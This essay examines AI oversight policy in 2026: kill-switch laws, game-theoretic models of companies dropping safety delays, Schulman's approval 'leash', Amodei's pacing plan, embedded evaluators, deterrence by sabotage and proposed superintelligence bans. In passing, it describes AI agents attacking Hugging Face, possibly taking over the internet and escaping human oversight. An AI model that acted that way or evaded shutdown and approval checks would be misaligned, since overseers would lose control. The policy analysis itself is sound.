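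Companies that judge themselves may dismiss real alarms. A duty to report incidents doesn't help if staff don't recognise them. It would be safer to agree on some triggers beforehand, such as any contact between a system under test and an outside company's servers, and to require a pause whenever one occurs. Embedded evaluators could also have the right to order a pause of, say, 24 hours, which the company could challenge but not ignore. They would need protection from being fired, since most of their pauses would probably prove unnecessary.

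A kill-switch law could make people less safe if it leads them to believe that somebody can always stop the system. No order to a company can recall copies that other people have downloaded. Lieu's bill requires companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems, but it requires an audit only after an emergency order. A company could therefore first discover during an emergency that its switch doesn't work, as Knight Capital did with its trading limits. Inspectors could prevent that by requiring regular shutdown drills and checking the results themselves.

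## Whether restraint survives competition

A company that makes its AI system wait may lose customers to one that doesn't. People who raise this objection often accept that powerful systems are dangerous, but they doubt that anyone can afford to be careful alone. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI system that has to wait for people is less useful than one that doesn't.
2. Some rivals won't make their systems wait.
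3. Customers, investors and armies will therefore favour those rivals.
4. One company's restraint then costs it a great deal and protects the public very little.

The first premise is true, but the disadvantage may be small. If only about 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, a company could delay those and let nearly everything else go ahead.

The more rivals a supplier has, the less its own restraint reduces the overall risk. Suppose ten suppliers rent out AI agents, and each supplier's agents independently have a 1% chance of causing a major blackout in a given year. The chance of at least one blackout that year is about 9.6%. If one supplier halves its own risk, that chance falls only to about 9.1%.

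### Two suppliers and a three-day delay

Suppose there are only two suppliers, A and B, and both hold risky changes for three days. Each earns $100 million a year as long as they have the same policy. If only one drops the delay, customers move to it, so it earns $140 million and the other earns $60 million. But a supplier that drops the delay also causes accidents that cost $50 million a year on average. It pays $10 million of that, and the public bears the rest. In millions of dollars a year, the suppliers are left with:

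| | B keeps the delay | B drops the delay |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the delay | A 100, B 100 | A 60, B 130 |
| A drops the delay | A 130, B 60 | A 90, B 90 |

Whatever B does, A earns $30 million more by dropping the delay. The same is true of B, so both drop it and end up with $90 million each, less than when both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public also loses $80 million a year.

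Both suppliers abandon the delay because the $40 million in extra sales is more than the $10 million they pay for accidents. Making each supplier liable for the full $50 million would reverse this, because dropping the delay would then leave it $10 million worse off whatever its rival did.

But liability works poorly for very large disasters. Suppose the $50 million is really a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a $100 billion catastrophe. A supplier worth $20 billion can't pay more than that, so its average cost is only $10 million a year, and it will drop the delay again. Compulsory insurance would help, as long as the insurer could pay.

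A shared rule also works if somebody enforces it. A fine of just over $30 million would deter violations if inspectors caught every one, but it would have to exceed $300 million if they caught one in ten.

Verification helps even without fines, because each supplier can promise to wait for as long as the other does. If B takes a year to notice that A has broken the promise, A gains $30 million before B retaliates. A then earns $10 million a year less than if both had kept waiting, so it loses that gain in three years. If an evaluator tells B after a month, A gains only $2.5 million and loses it in three months.

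That calculation assumes B would still be in business and able to retaliate. If a month's head start let A build a system that took over the whole market, B would find out too late to respond. Anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly therefore has good reason to distrust promises that are enforceable only after they are broken.

### When people are the slowest part

In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described a future in which this pressure is much stronger because AI systems outperform people at basically every job and mostly do what people intend. Companies would have strong reasons to put these systems in charge, since the systems decide faster than people and are easier to manage. Companies run by AI might operate much faster than those run by people, and Schulman thought the same could be true of armies and governments.

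A few human approvals can slow such a company a great deal. Suppose a project takes 200 decisions, one after another, and an AI system needs a minute for each. The project takes less than three and a half hours. If ten of the decisions also need a person's approval, and each approval takes four hours, the project takes more than 43 hours. Approvals for 5% of the decisions then take up over 90% of the time.

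Schulman proposed that developers train AI systems to ask for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing somebody. He called this a "leash". The person approving the action would have to understand the reasons for it and its costs and benefits, not just press "okay". The system might have to teach her the background first, and even quiz her. He thought companies could start now, since an assistant that asks before it spends money or shares a password is also harder for a fraudster to exploit.

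The system itself enforces the leash, so the leash isn't an external check. This is less of a weakness in the future Schulman was considering, where people have already made their systems broadly obedient, than it would be for a system with doubtful goals. He acknowledged that companies would be under a lot of pressure to drop the leash because it slows them down. He was more worried that once regulators got involved, every profession could lobby them to keep AI out of its work. He said New York's subway trains still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them. A law could stop companies from dropping the leash under competitive pressure, but it would need to define "consequential" narrowly so that professions couldn't use it to keep AI out of their work.

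### Britain refuses a switch of its own

Countries face a similar choice. In early September 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed amending a British cyber security bill to let the state order an emergency shutdown of an AI model. Working with the campaign group ControlAI, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a version in the House of Commons that would let a minister shut down data centres in the UK, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

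The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). The amendment could still go through Parliament, but the government's position made it less likely to become law, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026).

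Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more bluntly that a British switch can't protect Britain from superintelligences that American companies build. His argument supplied the headline of Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). Arab48 reports that he still thought having a switch was better than not having one, and that he wanted British politicians to concentrate on persuading the US to adopt rules that would slow development.

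The government's argument shows that a British switch would be insufficient, but not that it would be useless. If a dangerous system were running in a data centre near London, it would matter a lot whether a minister could close the building. Critics made the better objection that a minister can't use a switch against an attack nobody has noticed, and some attacks by AI agents had taken months to discover and were largely over by then.

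### Amodei's plan for slowing down together

If companies abandon restraint because each fears the others, the obvious remedy is to slow down together. The AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked for the ability to do this. No single company can create that ability, and somebody would still have to decide to use it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a three-step plan. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had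 done so.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are strong enough, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

In the two-supplier example, the first step provides verification and the second provides a shared rule. The second step is harder, partly because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. He wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

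Elon Musk, who heads xAI, endorsed the plan but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect people from a bad product, but it would not have stopped the attack in July, which came mostly from a model OpenAI had never released.

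In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's pace might help the leader stay ahead. This is a good reason for somebody other than the leading company to set the pace, though the plan may still be sound, since a shared rule can help the public whoever proposes it.

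### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic had made progress on the first step. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The employees can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute those removals.

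These terms were better than the ones under discussion ten days earlier. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

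OpenAI had also promised to embed evaluators, but in October it was still finalising contracts. That month it fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

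Competition also limits what evaluators can tell the public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company redacted much of METR's separate study of its research because publishing the causes of the speedup might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. His reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent rivals from using the report to check whether Anthropic is slowing down. Rivals would need at least a summary they trust for a conditional promise to work.

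The study also showed no sign yet of a slowdown. This is a weak test of whether the plan works, because METR collected its evidence around the time of Amodei's first essay. But the limits on pace were still only a proposal two months later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined possible laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern the general pace of development. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

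Amodei also thinks careful companies can gain from competition. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the two-supplier example, a good reputation would reduce the $40 million in sales that a supplier gains by dropping the delay. If the gain fell below $10 million, both suppliers would keep the delay without any law.

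Amodei acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi considers that acceleration the main problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead makes others race too, and that even its safety practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right about the practices, rivals who copy them while racing harder may leave everyone in more danger.

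### The White House accord and the hotline with China

The US government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page White House accord on "super intelligence". It asks each company for internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditors and a board committee. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

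President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could comply even if one hired a much stricter auditor than the other. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. Such standards would be valuable because a shared rule must define what counts as breaking it.

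Also in September, during a state visit by China's president, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI as well, with another exchange due by November. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power station by accident, a quick call might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. But a hotline doesn't slow AI development, and neither government had agreed to limit its own companies' progress.

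### Sabotage as a deterrent

Countries might restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other. A country would hold back from rushing to build superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals would then be an external check on both the AI system and the company that built it.

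"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, predicts that the largest training projects will need data centres too big to hide. A rival could try to stop such a project with secret sabotage or a cyberattack and, if that failed, threaten to bomb the buildings. To keep the conflict limited, the paper suggests agreeing on which projects are unacceptable, building data centres far from cities and using AI to help with inspections.

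The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that countries would behave this way. The threat works only if a country believes its rival will notice the project, understand how important it is and risk war to stop it. Countries have often failed to act on clearer threats. North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it building nuclear weapons, and superintelligence is much harder to define than a bomb.

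Each of these steps can fail. If a rival has a 70% chance of detecting a project in time, a 50% chance of deciding to act and a 60% chance of stopping it, the rival would stop only 21% of projects. Developers could also make detection harder by spreading the work over smaller data centres, though this would be somewhat less efficient. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, and it would probably get harder as AI systems replaced more of the workers a rival could bribe.

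The greatest danger is that missile strikes on another country's data centres could start a full-scale war, possibly a nuclear one. A government could also attack by mistake because it overestimated what its rival was building. And a bombed data centre might have been running hospitals and power grids as well as the dangerous project. thezvi still thinks governments should have the option as a last resort. That seems reasonable, but a threat this risky to carry out is a poor substitute for an agreement that countries can verify.

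### Banning superintelligence

Some people think that no check would be good enough, so nobody should build a superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing one until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio signed the statement. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would also temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which half of US adults said development should be paused.

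The best argument for a ban is that it replaces the problem of confining a superintelligence with one that people can still solve. Inspectors have to find secret data centres, which means outwitting other people rather than a superintelligence.

A ban needs a definition, and the existing ones conflict. Sobel's amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Nobody could apply this test to a system before it is built, so a ban would probably have to restrict something inspectors can measure, such as the amount of computing used in training. In September Trump told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in an American document the term may now refer to an ordinary chatbot.

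A ban in one country, like a kill switch in one country, does little to stop companies elsewhere. Sobel also planned a bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI" in Britain, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, but most of the leading companies are based in other countries. Supporters of a ban therefore want a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft in 2025 that would limit the size of training projects and require monitoring of large collections of AI chips. Controls built into chips could help enforce such a treaty, but countries would have to coordinate to put them in every advanced chip, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes.

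A treaty is easier to enforce when cheating takes longer. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project needs two years, they have a 92% chance of finding it before it finishes. If better methods cut the time to six months, the chance falls to 47%. Faster AI research therefore makes a treaty harder to verify, which is an argument for negotiating one early.

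### If the careful country slows down

The opposite view is that restraint leaves superintelligence to whoever cares least about safety. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly for this reason, since he doesn't want authoritarian states to "build AI first". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected even a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

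Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to cost America its lead. If so, American companies could use part of the lead for safety. But even if a slowdown did make it more likely that a rival would finish first, hurrying isn't necessarily safer. Suppose a careful country can either take its time or hurry, and a disaster here means either losing control of the system or a government using it to do terrible harm:

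| The careful country's choice | Chance it finishes first | Chance of disaster if it does | Total chance if the rival's is 30% | Total chance if the rival's is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take its time | 60% | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| Hurry | 90% | 20% | 21% | 24% |

Hurrying and taking its time are equally dangerous for the country if the rival has a 50% chance of causing a disaster by finishing first, so the country should take its time if the chance is 30% and hurry if it is 60%. People who disagree about racing may therefore agree on the reasoning and disagree only about how dangerous the rival is or how much riskier it is to hurry, and nobody has measured either.

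A country can also try to slow its rival. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to prevent the theft of American models. If these measures gave the careful country an 80% chance of finishing first without hurrying, its total risk would be only 16%, even with the more dangerous rival. But the third step of Amodei's plan requires China's agreement, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Measures that would make it safer for America to slow down could also make China less willing to do so.
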